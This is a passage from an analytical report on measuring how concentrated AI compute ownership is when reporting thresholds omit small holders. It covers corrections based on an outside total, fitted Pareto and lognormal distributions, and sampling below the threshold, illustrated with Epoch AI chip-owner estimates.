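a standard formula that *From Gravity to Confinement* (2026), a paper on wealth redistribution, lists among others. With α = 1.5 the Gini is 0.5, and with α = 2 it is 0.33. The smallest size m does not appear in the formula.

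Now remove everyone below a threshold t. Among the holders that remain, the proportion larger than x is

(m/x)^α ÷ (m/t)^α = (t/x)^α.

Sizes above the threshold t again follow a Pareto distribution with the same α, but the smallest size is now t instead of m. Taufer, Santi and colleagues (2018), in *On a property of the inequality curve λ(p)*, point out this property because it lets a statistician estimate α whatever the threshold. The same property leaves the Gini unchanged.

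The list can overstate concentration by other measures even when the Gini is unchanged. With α = 1.5 and a threshold at four times the smallest size, an eighth of the holders remain, and they have half of the compute. The Gini is 0.5 before and after, but every listed holder's share doubles, and the HHI rises by a factor of between two and four.

Actual compute holdings can match this result only roughly, for two reasons. First, the formula describes a very large population, but a list of compute holders may have only five or ten names. The calculated Gini cannot exceed 1 − 1/N, which tends to lower it in a list that short, and a single company can change it a great deal. Second, a Pareto distribution has no largest size, but money, power and the supply of chips limit a real company's fleet. *From Gravity to Confinement* notes that such an upper limit lowers the Gini. A threshold then lowers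 it further by narrowing the range between the smallest and largest sizes. With α = 2 and a largest size 100 times the smallest, the Gini is 0.33. A threshold at ten times the smallest size reduces it to 0.27.

A Gini coefficient from a truncated list is best read as a measure of inequality among large holders only. Comparing it with the Gini of another list makes little sense unless the two lists have similar thresholds and numbers of holders.

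### A simulation with missing news websites

Economists have tested how much missing holders could affect estimates of concentration in media ownership. In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) collected data on 4,578 news websites with substantial political coverage in ten Western countries. They measured each site's market share by its number of visitors and calculated an HHI for each country.

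Matter and Widmer's data on websites have gaps like those in a list with a threshold. Amazon's Alexa service supplied the traffic figures, but not for sites with too few visitors. In Canada, 379 of the 461 sites had traffic data. Ownership records are also missing more often for small sites. Matter and Widmer could identify the owner of only about 40% of American sites, but when they weighted sites by traffic, coverage was at least 83% in every country. The share of holders covered can therefore be a poor guide to c, which depends on the holders' size.

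The simulation added hypothetical sites to each country and recalculated the HHI of the companies that directly own the sites. The number of added sites ranged from 10% to 100% of the number observed, in steps of 10 percentage points. Each added site had the same traffic as the country's median site. In one version every added site had a separate owner, and in the other a single company owned them all.

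When the missing sites were assumed to have separate owners, adding them lowered the HHI, as the formula predicts. If the missing sites numbered up to half of those observed, the original HHI was too high by at most 0.08, or 800 points on the usual 10,000-point scale. Switzerland and Poland were among the most sensitive countries. With a single owner for all the missing sites, the HHI stayed fairly stable even when the number of sites doubled. The added sites enlarged the market and so lowered every other owner's share, but they also gave their own owner a large share.

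Matter and Widmer conclude that their estimates are relatively robust. That seems fair for most of the ten countries, seven of which had an HHI of 0.14 or less. But an error of 800 points (0.08) can change the classification of a country near a dividing line. Switzerland's HHI was 0.22, and a drop of the full 0.08 would move it from their "moderate" band to "low". By the formula above, coverage would have to be roughly 80% in Switzerland to produce an error that large, or 88% in Poland, where the HHI was 0.35.

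For compute, the simulation is useful mainly for showing the direction of the bias and how much depends on who owns the missing part. The figure of 800 points doesn't transfer, because it reflects how visitors are distributed among news sites. The median is also a poor guess for the size of holders below a reporting threshold. Matter and Widmer chose it as a generous assumption, since they expected missing sites to be smaller. On a list of large compute holders, the median holder is itself large, and every holder below the threshold is smaller than any on the list.

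In the invented market, the median of the five listed companies is 150 units. Adding two hypothetical companies of that size gives an HHI of 1,736, and adding five gives 1,155. The true figure is 1,670. The first estimate is close by luck, because two companies add 300 units to the total when 200 are missing. Adding five companies adds 750 units and turns an overestimate into a serious underestimate. An analyst who starts from the amount of missing compute doesn't have to guess the number of missing companies.

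Matter and Widmer also had good reason to assume that no large site was missing. They checked three directories against each other, and a commercial traffic service would be unlikely to miss a popular site. Lists of compute holders may omit a large holder, and neither the proof nor a simulation with median-sized holders covers that case.

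## Correct the estimate with an outside total

The simplest correction is to divide each reported holding by T, an estimate of all the compute in the market, instead of by the sum of the reported holdings. In the invented market of 25 companies, this gives the true share of the largest company (30%) and the true CR3 (65%) without assuming anything about who holds the 200 units missing from the list.

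An analyst can't calculate the HHI exactly from the reports and an outside total, because the HHI includes the squared shares of companies below the reporting threshold, whose individual sizes are unknown. But the threshold limits how large those shares can be, so the analyst can calculate a range for the HHI.

### Bounds on the HHI

On the 0 to 1 scale, with xᵢ for the holding that company i reports,

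Σ(xᵢ/T)² ≤ HHI ≤ Σ(xᵢ/T)² + τ(1 − c).

The lower bound is the sum of the reported holders' squared shares only. The upper bound adds τ(1 − c), the largest possible sum of the missing holders' squared shares, as proved in the previous section.

In the invented market, the lower bound is the 1,650 already found by restoring the missing units to the total. The threshold is 4% of the market and a fifth of the compute is missing, so the upper bound adds 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 80 points. The range is therefore 1,650 to 1,730, which includes the true value of 1,670. The upper bound corresponds to five companies, each just under the threshold of 40 units, holding all 200 missing units.

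A low threshold makes this range narrow even when many holders are missing. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% of a market's compute and the list omits half of that compute. More than 500 holders must then be missing, since each has less than 0.1%. Their squared shares still sum to at most 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 5 points, however many holders are missing.

An outside total helps much less in estimating the Gini coefficient, which depends on how many small holders there are. If five companies with almost 40 units each hold the missing 200 units, the Gini is 0.42. If 200 companies hold one unit each, it is 0.78. Both cases fit the same list and the same T, so the analyst would also need a count of the missing holders.

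### What an error in the total does

The reported holders' part of the HHI varies with 1/T², so a T that is 1% too high makes it about 2% too low. Larger errors soon outweigh the uncertainty about the missing holders:

| T used | Error in T | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% too low | 2,037 | 2,086 |
| 1,000 | None | 1,650 | 1,730 |
| 1,100 | 10% too high | 1,364 | 1,463 |

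With either wrong total, the range misses the true HHI of 1,670 by hundreds of points. The range is narrowest when T is too low, because less compute seems to be missing, so a narrow range doesn't mean the estimate is good. In the worst case, T = 800, no compute seems to be missing and the analyst gets the uncorrected HHI of 2,578.

If T is the only uncertain figure, an analyst can calculate the range for the HHI by applying the formula at each end of T's range. An analyst who is 90% confident that T is between 900 and 1,100 would report an HHI between 1,364 (the lower bound when T is 1,100) and 2,086 (the upper bound when T is 900).

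When the holdings are uncertain as well, simulation is easier:

1. Draw a random value for each uncertain input, such as the price of a chip or a company's share of a chipmaker's sales.
2. Use those values to calculate every holding and T. Discard the draw if the holdings add up to more than T.
3. Calculate the two bounds on the HHI.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper ones.

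The second step matters most when the holdings and T come from the same data. If an analyst gets holdings from a register and T from chipmakers' sales, the errors are largely independent and can be drawn separately. But if both are estimated from the same sales figures, an error that raises T usually raises some of the holdings too. Drawing the errors separately would then exaggerate the uncertainty in the shares.

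### Precedents from tax returns and industry statistics

Economists who study top incomes have long had the same problem. Piketty and Saez (2003), in *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998*, used tax returns to measure the share of income that went to the richest Americans. Before 1944 most people earned too little to have to file, so the returns covered only the top of the distribution. For those years, Piketty and Saez divided the top groups' incomes, taken from the returns, by an estimate of all income in the country, taken from the national accounts. They found that the top tenth received between 40 and 45% of income for much of the interwar period, and little more than 30% by the end of the Second World War.

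They also needed to estimate how many families and single adults there were, because the top tenth of the people who file is a much smaller group than the top tenth of everyone. Concentration ratios avoid this complication because the three largest holders of compute are the same no matter how many small ones exist.

*Top Incomes in the Long Run of History* (Atkinson, Piketty and Saez, 2011) reviews studies of top incomes in more than twenty countries and describes two ways to estimate total income. One starts from tax returns and adds an estimate for people who didn't file. The other starts from the national accounts and subtracts kinds of income that tax returns don't include. For compute, the first method would add an estimate for small holders to the total from a register. The second would start from chip sales and subtract chips outside the definition, such as those not yet installed.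 The second is usually more practical because a handful of chipmakers sell nearly all the chips.

The bounds on the HHI come from industrial economics. Richard Schmalensee (1977), in *Using the H-Index of Concentration with Published Data*, compared ways to approximate the HHI when official statistics gave only concentration ratios, and Claudio Michelini and Michael Pickford (1985) derived upper and lower limits from the same kind of data. If an analyst knew only that the four largest companies in the invented market have 75% between them, the HHI could be anywhere from 1,406, with four equal leaders, to 5,625, with one company holding nearly all of the 75%. Maurizio Naldi and Marta Flamini (2014) worked out the bounds for a case closer to a list of compute holders, in which the individual shares of the largest companies are known and the rest are not.

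Akimitsu includes the unnamed remainder in the market total without squaring it, reports only the lower of these bounds, and calls it conservative. The bound is conservative in how it treats the remainder, but it can still be too high if the total is too low. Akimitsu uses the source's published world or national total unless the sum of the listed holdings is larger. This keeps every share at or below 100%, but it won't reveal a published total that is moderately wrong.

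The missing upper bound can affect a conclusion. Akimitsu's HHI of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure is below the 1,800 line. Suppose that this figure includes only the three largest companies, which together have 63%. The third-largest must then have at least 13%. If the analyst knows only that the other companies are no larger than the third, the upper bound is about 1,900 or more. If the analyst also knows that no other company has more than 4%, for example, the upper bound falls to about 1,560. A good limit on the size of the largest unnamed holder can therefore serve in place of a formal threshold.

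### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 can serve as T for the ownership of AI chips. Nvidia accounts for most of this total. According to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's dataset of chip sales, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by taking the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splitting it between chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated average price.

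Nvidia's disclosures offer a partial check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If Huang's figures are exact, the model's Blackwell figure is about 15% too low. A Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so the two differences combine to a net shortfall of about 850,000 H100e, or 4% of the total. That is a fairly small error for an estimate built from revenue and prices, although one comparison with round numbers can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

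The other chipmakers disclose less. Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it makes, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design and supply the chips, and divides that by an estimated price per chip. It relies mainly on an Amazon disclosure for Trainium2 chips and on outside analysts for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Nvidia estimates as the most reliable and the Trainium estimates as the least.

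Past revisions also indicate the likely error. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data, a January 2026 update raised the estimated computing capacity of all TPUs by 36%, mostly because Epoch AI now thought Google had moved to newer chips faster. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Its current range for TPU capacity is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, which is less than 20% either side of the central estimate. The 36% revision suggests that this range may be too narrow.

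The total also leaves out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI thinks these are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. Including them would raise Meta's and Microsoft's shares somewhat.

### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset of owners combines several sources to estimate who owns the Nvidia chips. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how that revenue divides between companies. Epoch AI then adjusts the split using each company's capital spending. The adjusted split for 2025 gives Microsoft about 21%, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7 to 8%. Epoch AI also assumes that these companies pay 5 to 10% less per chip than smaller customers, so they get 3 to 6% more chips for their money than they would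 at the average price.

Epoch AI assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. For xAI it uses the capacity of the company's operating data centers, which probably understates what xAI had bought by then.

By these estimates, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together own most of the world's AI compute. Published figures for their combined share vary. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), an April 10 article based on Epoch AI's data, gives "more than 60%". Epoch AI gives "about two-thirds" in its newsletter, "over 70%" in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and 71% for the end of 2025 elsewhere.

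A correction to the data probably explains most of the difference. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the owners dataset records that until April 15 the Nvidia chips attributed to Oracle were also counted in the "Other" group. This double counting inflated the total by about a million H100e, or 5%. The five companies own a little over 14 million H100e, which is 68% of 21 million but 71% of 20 million, so the correction alone could raise their combined share by three percentage points. Epoch AI doesn't itself give this explanation for the different figures.

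### The HHI of chip owners at the end of 2025

The table uses rounded holdings from Network World for the five largest owners, Epoch AI's estimates for CoreWeave and xAI, and a total of 20 million.

| Owner | Million H100e | Share of the total | Squared share, in HHI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 |
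| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| All others | 4.35 | 21.7% | 0 to 93 |
| Total | 20.0 | 100% | 1,265 to about 1,360 |

Leaving out the 4.35 million H100e in the last group gives an HHI of about 2,070 for the seven named companies, well above the 1,800 line. Calculating shares of the outside total instead lowers the HHI to between 1,265 and 1,360, equivalent to seven or eight equal owners. CR3 falls from 70% to 55%.

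The upper bound assumes that no unnamed owner has more than CoreWeave's 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI's dataset has no formal threshold, so this limit serves as one. Epoch AI considers CoreWeave "likely the sixth-largest owner" of Nvidia compute. Its estimate of CoreWeave's size is unusually well supported. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI divided the added power by the newer chips' power use to get a running fleet of about 781,000 H100e, then added chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

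The unnamed owners are probably much smaller than this limit. Tesla, one of the few with a published figure, reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI cloud companies in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave has an interest in repeating that estimate, which doesn't cover Asia or the Middle East. If no unnamed owner had more than 200,000 H100e, the remainder would add only about 22 points.

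A mistake about the limit wouldn't matter much either. If a single company owned the entire remainder, it would add 473 points, for an HHI of about 1,740. So with these holdings and this total, the HHI of chip owners is below 1,800 however the remainder is divided among unnamed owners.

### Why China isn't one owner

The remainder includes Epoch AI's combined category for mainland Chinese companies, which has just over 5% of the total. Squaring that share as if it belonged to one owner would add just under 30 points. If ten companies owned equal shares of those chips, they would add only about 3. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the category doesn't mean ownership by the Chinese government, and nothing in the data suggests that one company controls the chips.

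The error grows when smuggled chips are included. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. It added them to the dataset as a separate category at the end of April 2026. Nvidia had already sold these chips, so counting them as Chinese should reduce "Other" and leave the total unchanged. At the high end of the estimate, China's share would be about 13%, and treating China as one owner and squaring that share would add about 175 points.

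Smuggling also makes the limit based on CoreWeave less certain. On the official figures, one Chinese company would need about 80% of the country's AI compute to exceed 852,000 H100e. On the highest estimate of smuggling, it would need only a third, which is harder to rule out. But even a Chinese company with 1.3 million H100e would itself add only 42 points, which wouldn't change the estimate much.

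A measure of concentration by country can treat China as a single holder, but it must then combine the American companies too. The seven named owners are all American and together hold 78% of the total, which alone puts the HHI above 6,000. Akimitsu finds a similar gap among developers of advanced models, with an index of about 500 by company and more than 5,000 by country. An index that squares China's combined share alongside Google's and Microsoft's individual shares measures concentration neither by country nor by company.

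### How far errors in the data could move the result

Google contributes about half of the HHI, so errors in estimating its holdings affect the index more than errors in dividing the rest among the other companies. For example, moving half a million H100e from Microsoft to Amazon would lower the HHI by only about 12 points.

A simulation should recalculate T in every draw, because most of Google's compute is in TPUs, which are also part of T. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for TPUs, Google would have about 4.2 million H100e out of a total of 19.2 million, and the lower bound on the HHI would be 1,173. At the high end, Google would have 5.6 million out of 20.6 million, and the lower bound would be 1,342. Changing Google's holdings but keeping the total at 20 million would give lower bounds of 1,081 and 1,424, a range twice as wide.

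Errors in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales partly cancel out for the same reason. Epoch AI calculates most owners' Nvidia holdings as shares of that total, so if the total is 10% too high, so are those holdings. The owners' shares of all compute change only to the extent that some owners rely more on Nvidia than others. Epoch AI also notes that two companies' ranges can overlap even when the data leave little doubt about which has more Nvidia compute, because both ranges include the same uncertainty about total sales.

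Holdings and T must also refer to the same stage in a chip's life. Allowing three months for installation lowers Epoch AI's estimate for Google from about 5 million H100e to 4 million, and the world total from 20 million to 16 million, so Google's share is 25% either way. Dividing 5 million by 16 million would raise that share to 31% and add about 350 points to the HHI.

Using a different unit would also change the shares. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a newer Epoch AI index of how many requests a chip can serve when it runs AI agents. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's compute by 8-bit operations but about 73% by this index. Google would probably have a smaller share by this index because most of its compute is in TPUs, and since Google is the largest owner, the HHI could well be lower. However,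 the index is itself estimated with a model, and in a test with one large AI model, Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half the throughput that the index predicted.

If the owners' holdings are right, T would have to be below about 17 million, 15% less than Epoch AI's figure, for the HHI to reach 1,800. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites a total close to that from Stanford University's AI Index 2026, which puts worldwide capacity at 17.1 million H100e by early 2026. Dividing the holdings in the table by that total would give an HHI between 1,730 and 1,770. But this total and Epoch AI's may cover different chips or count them at different dates, so an analyst who prefers the lower one needs estimates of the owners' holdings on the same basis before calculating shares.

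## Correct the estimate when no outside total exists

Without an outside total, the five reports from the invented market are consistent with almost any HHI between zero and the uncorrected 2,578. Adding holders below the threshold only lowers the HHI, and the reports don't rule out ten thousand other companies with 39 units each. The largest company's share is likewise at most 37.5% and could be close to zero.

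An analyst can narrow this range by assuming that holdings follow a known distribution, or by collecting new data on small holders. Assuming a distribution takes less work, but the result depends heavily on which one the analyst picks.

### Fit a distribution to the reports

Let f(x) be the probability density of holdings in the whole market and F(x) the proportion of holders with no more than x. The reports include only holdings above t, so the density of a reported holding is

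f(x) / (1 − F(t)).

The analyst chooses a family of distributions and finds the parameters under which the reported holdings are most likely. To calculate the likelihood of each reported holding, the analyst divides its probability density by the proportion of holders that would be above the threshold under those parameters.

For a Pareto distribution this is αt^α / x^(α+1), which doesn't include the smallest size m. The reports can therefore help to estimate α, but they contain no information about how small the smallest holders are. With n reports, the most likely value is

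α = n / Σ ln(x/t),

with a standard error of about α/√n. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the same estimator, but define their exponent so that it is larger by one.

In the invented market t is 40, and the logarithms of 300/40, 200/40, 150/40, 100/40 and 50/40 add up to 6.09. This makes α 5/6.09 = 0.82, with a standard error of 0.37. Extending the fitted curve below the threshold gives an expected missing total of

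n × t × α/(1 − α) × (1 − (m/t)^(1−α)).

If the smallest company has 10 units, the estimated missing total is about 202 units. If the smallest has 1 unit, the estimate is about 444. The first estimate is close to the true figure of 200 only by luck, because it corresponds to about 11 missing companies with an average of 19 units, when there are really 20 with 10 each.

With so few reports, the standard error is only a rough guide. The exact 90% confidence interval for α runs from 0.32 to 1.50, and the table shows what each end implies.

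| α | Missing units if the smallest holding is 10 | HHI | Missing units if the smallest holding is 1 | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 58 | 2,259 | 88 | 2,113 |
| 0.82 | 202 | 1,689 | 444 | 1,102 |
| 1.50 | 604 | 899 | 3,235 | 114 |

The estimator also overestimates α in small samples, by 25% on average with five reports. Correcting for this lowers the estimate of α to 0.66 and the two central estimates of missing compute to 145 and 275 units.

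A few more reports wouldn't help much. The US proposal of 2024 would have applied to at most 15 companies, by the government's estimate. With 15 reports and the same α of 0.82, the 90% interval would be 0.51 to 1.20. If the smallest holding were a fortieth of the threshold, the missing total would be more than seven times as large at the top of that interval as at the bottom. The interval also includes 1, so it would be unclear whether the missing total approaches a limit as m gets smaller (α below 1) or grows without limit (α of 1 or more). Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 67 reports. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 for a reliable estimate of the exponent.

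The estimates of chip owners at the end of 2025 allow a test of this extrapolation. If a rule had required owners with more than 800,000 H100e to report, six would have done so, from Google with 5 million to CoreWeave with 850,000, and α would have been 1.04. The fitted curve implies 9.9 million H100e below the threshold if the smallest owner has 120,000, about as many as Tesla, and 24 million if the smallest has 10,000. Epoch AI's total leaves only 4.9 million for owners below the threshold. The extrapolated HHI would be about 860 in the first case and 360 in the second, far below the roughly 1,260 to 1,360 obtained with the outside total.

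### Try a lognormal distribution

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a normal distribution, is the usual alternative to the Pareto. Holders are most common at an intermediate size and become rarer on either side, whereas in a Pareto distribution the smallest sizes are the most common.

The truncated lognormal that best fits the five reports has a median of about 126 units, with only 4% of holders below the threshold. Under this fit, the reports miss an expected 0.2 companies and about 7 units, and the HHI would be about 2,540. The Pareto fit to the same reports implied hundreds of missing units.

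A test in Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), *Gibrat's law for cities*, compares the two distributions using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of ln(x/t). The coefficient is 1 for a Pareto distribution and lower for a truncated lognormal. It is 0.56 for the five reports, which seems to favor the lognormal, but five draws from a Pareto distribution would give a value that low about 14% of the time. The test therefore doesn't reject the Pareto at the usual 5 or 10% level, and both curves remain acceptable even though only one of them implies that much is missing.

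### What happened with city sizes

Economists studying city sizes had a similar problem until they obtained the missing data. Much of the research on American cities used only the 135 largest cities or metropolitan areas. According to a referee cited in Eeckhout (2004), *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, this was because a government yearbook listed only that many. For metropolitan areas, this cut-off gives an α of 0.999, almost exactly the 1 that Zipf's law predicts. Eeckhout found that α was 1.114 for the largest 67 areas and 0.850 for all 276, so the close match with Zipf's law depended on where the yearbook's list ended.

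Eeckhout then used the 2000 census, which covered 25,359 cities, towns and villages with populations from 1 person to 8 million. A Pareto line fitted to the 135 largest, those with at least 155,554 people, had an α of 1.354 and explained 99% of the variation. The table compares an extrapolation from that fit with the number of places the census counted.

| Minimum population | Places implied by the fit | Places in the census |
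|---|---|---|
| 19,383 | 2,300 | 2,000 |
| 6,592 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 1,378 | 81,000 | 12,500 |
| 42 | 9.2 million | 25,000 |

The extrapolation is reasonable down to about an eighth of the original cut-off, then fails badly. Even if it stopped at 1,378 people, it would put about 350 million people in places below the cut-off, when the whole country had 281 million. An analyst using it would estimate that the largest 135 places had about 15% of the population of all places, when they had 30%.

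Eeckhout thought the full data looked lognormal. He showed that if sizes are lognormal, a Pareto fit gives a lower α each time the cut-off falls. In his data, α fell from 1.354 for 135 places to 1.125 for 5,000 and 0.534 for 25,000. A goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 1%, which would normally count against the lognormal, but Eeckhout argued that the test exaggerates small deviations in such a large sample.

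An analyst can look for the same warning sign in a compute register by raising the threshold and refitting. In the invented market, raising it from 40 to 90 units increases α from 0.82 to 1.53. But only four reports remain and the standard error is 0.76, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

Levy (2009), in a comment also titled *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, objected that the lognormal did not fit the largest 0.6% of places, which had more than 23% of the population. He found that these places followed a Pareto distribution. Eeckhout (2009) replied, under the same title, that Levy had misread a graph whose logarithmic scales magnify small differences among the largest cities. He also warned that researchers who can choose the cut-off can pick one that favors their preferred hypothesis.

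Malevergne and colleagues found that the two men disagreed largely because their tests were weak. Eeckhout's test allowed an error of 142 ranks either way, which is small for the 10,000th city but too wide to be useful for the 10th. With a more powerful test, they concluded that the largest 1,000 or so cities followed a Pareto distribution with an α of about 1.4, and that a lognormal fit the smaller ones better. They also compared the cities with simulated lognormal data, using a standard deviation of 1.25 where Eeckhout had reported 1.75. The lower value probably exaggerates the contrast in the simulation, but the test doesn't use it.

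Later studies also favored a mixture. Ioannides and Skouras, responding to the debate, found a sudden switch from lognormal to Pareto among large cities. Giesen, Zimmermann and Suedekum (2010), in *The size distribution across all cities*, found that a distribution with a lognormal middle and Pareto tails at both ends fitted data from eight countries better than a simple lognormal. Giesen and Suedekum (2012), in *The Size Distribution across all "Cities"*, found that the same distribution was an excellent fit for American cities, whether they defined cities by administrative boundaries or as economic areas.

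If compute holdings are like this, even a perfect fit to the large holders would be poor evidence about the small ones. Nobody knows whether they are. Economists had a complete census and still took several years to agree roughly on the shape of the distribution of city sizes, while an analyst with a compute register has only a few reports from the largest holders.

### Test the fit

Clauset and colleagues recommend two tests of a Pareto fit. In the first, the analyst measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one. The analyst then generates a few thousand artificial datasets from the fitted distribution, fits a Pareto to each one and measures the gap in the same way. The p-value is the proportion of artificial datasets with a larger gap than the real data, and Clauset and colleagues reject the Pareto if the p-value is 0.1 or less.

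The second test compares how likely the data are under the Pareto and under an alternative such as the lognormal. It also estimates whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, so the result can be inconclusive.

They applied both tests to 24 datasets, and 17 passed the first. But the second could rule out the lognormal for only one dataset, the sizes of files sent over the web. For American cities it favored neither distribution, even with 580 cities in the fitted range. The list of the 400 richest Americans by net worth, which has a cut-off much like that of a compute register, failed the first test.

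These tests can show that a Pareto distribution is wrong, but a pass means little when the list is short. Clauset and colleagues found that with 100 observations or fewer, the first test usually couldn't reject the Pareto even for data they had drawn from a lognormal or an exponential distribution. The five reports from the invented market also pass, although its twenty companies are all the same size, which is nothing like a Pareto. Clauset and colleagues also warn that curves which are indistinguishable within the data can give enormously different answers outside it. Their warning is about predicting rare, very large events, but the same problem occurs in the city data when the curves are extended to smaller sizes.

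### Count the small holders

The easiest new information to collect is the number of holders below the threshold. A regulator could get it by asking every company with AI chips to declare whether it is above or below the threshold, without giving a figure. The data would then be censored instead of truncated, meaning that the number of holders below the threshold is known but the size of their holdings is not.

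Suppose the regulator in the invented market announces that twenty companies are below 40 units. Together they must have less than 800 units, so the market total is between 800 and 1,600. The largest company's share is then between 19 and 37.5%, and the HHI is between 770 and 2,578. These limits don't require assuming a distribution, but they are wide.

The count is more useful when combined with a fitted curve. For the Pareto, it determines the size of the smallest holding, which the reports alone could not. If α is 0.82 and twenty companies are below the threshold, the smallest has about 5.6 units, the missing total is 272 units, and the HHI is about 1,480. Over the 90% interval for α, the HHI ranges from about 1,160 to 2,090, compared with 114 to 2,259 in the earlier table.

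The count also brings the estimates from the two distributions closer together. The earlier lognormal fit implied that only a fifth of a company was missing, which is plainly wrong once the regulator has counted twenty. Refitting the lognormal with the count gives about 177 missing units and an HHI of about 1,765, so both central estimates of the HHI are now below 1,800. The Pareto estimate of missing compute is now 272 units. Without the count, the lognormal gave about 7 units and the Pareto 202 or 444.

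### Sample below the threshold

A regulator that can list the small holders can also ask some of them for their actual holdings. It doesn't need to ask them all if it chooses at random and knows each company's chance of selection. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, showed how to estimate a total from such a sample, by dividing each holding by the company's probability of selection:

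estimated total = Σ xᵢ/πᵢ,

where πᵢ is the probability for company i. Companies above the threshold must report, so their probability is 1 and their holdings count once. If the regulator picks five of the twenty small companies, each has a probability of 1/4 and its holding counts four times. A company with 25 units then adds 100 to the estimate in a quarter of all possible samples and nothing in the rest, which averages out to 25. Dividing the squared holdings by the same probabilities gives the sum of squares for the HHI.

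To see how precise this estimate is, suppose instead that ten of the small companies have 4 units each, six have 10 and four have 25. Their total is still 200 units, and the true HHI is 1,683. A random sample of five companies estimates the missing total with a standard error of about 63 units, and the estimated HHI would fall between about 1,400 and 2,060 in 90% of samples. With a sample of ten, the standard error is 36 units and the range is 1,510 to 1,880.

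The regulator can get a more precise estimate by giving companies that are probably larger a higher chance of selection. As de Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, the method remains unbiased when the probabilities differ, as long as they are all known and above zero. If electricity bills identify the four companies with 25 units, the regulator can ask all four and pick four of the other sixteen at random. The standard error then falls to 21 units, less than half that of a simple random sample of eight.

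A survey that companies join voluntarily doesn't have this advantage. Nobody knows the probability that a given company will take part, and companies that are proud of their fleets may be more willing to join. De Waal and Scholtus note that estimates from such samples are likely to have selection bias. The same applies to a random sample if many of the selected companies refuse to answer.

### Why weights can't replace companies with no chance of selection

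Companies below a reporting threshold have a selection probability of zero. Their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and they have no reported holdings to multiply by it. They therefore contribute nothing to the estimated total, which stays at 800 however many times the regulator repeats the exercise.

An analyst could instead give more weight to the companies that reported. If the analyst knew the correct total was 1,000, a weight of 1.25 on each company would raise the estimate from 800 to that figure. But the extra 200 units would then represent additional large companies, as if the market had one and a quarter companies with 300 units. The HHI would be 2,063 instead of 1,670.

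Statistical agencies have long dealt with this problem because they often leave small businesses out of surveys on purpose, a practice called cut-off sampling. Haziza, Chauvet and Deville (2008) describe it as an option when the excluded units contribute little to the total and would be expensive to include. They warn that simple estimates can be strongly biased if the excluded units differ from the rest. The companies excluded from reports of compute holdings differ by definition, because they hold less compute.

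Calibration can partly correct the estimate by using something the agency knows about every company, including those left out. Suppose the five large companies in the invented market use 400 megawatts for their 800 units, and the twenty small ones together use 125 megawatts. Applying the large companies' ratio of 2 units per megawatt gives an estimate of 250 missing units. But if the small companies have older chips that provide only 1.6 units per megawatt, the true figure is 200. The estimate of 250 would then give bounds on the HHI of about 1,500 and 1,590, a narrow range that does not include the true value.

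Guadarrama, Molina and Tillé (2020), in *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling*, studied calibration and a related method that predicts the missing values with a statistical model. Both methods reduced the bias considerably when the included and excluded units followed similar models. But Guadarrama and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot be checked for the excluded units. A small random sample below the threshold would provide that check, and an agency that can collect one may as well use it to estimate the missing total directly.

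### Which remedy to use

The table orders the remedies by how wide a range each gives for the HHI in the invented market. The ranges for fitted curves and samples are at 90% confidence, while the HHI is certain to fall within the ranges for the reports alone and the count alone. The sampling rows use the version of the market where the small companies differ in size, which has a true HHI of 1,683 instead of 1,670.

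| Information beyond the five reports | Range of the HHI | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of eight small companies, including the four largest | 1,580 to 1,800 | A list of small holders with a rough guide to size |
| Random sample of ten | 1,510 to 1,880 | A list of small holders |
| Random sample of five | 1,400 to 2,060 | A list of small holders |
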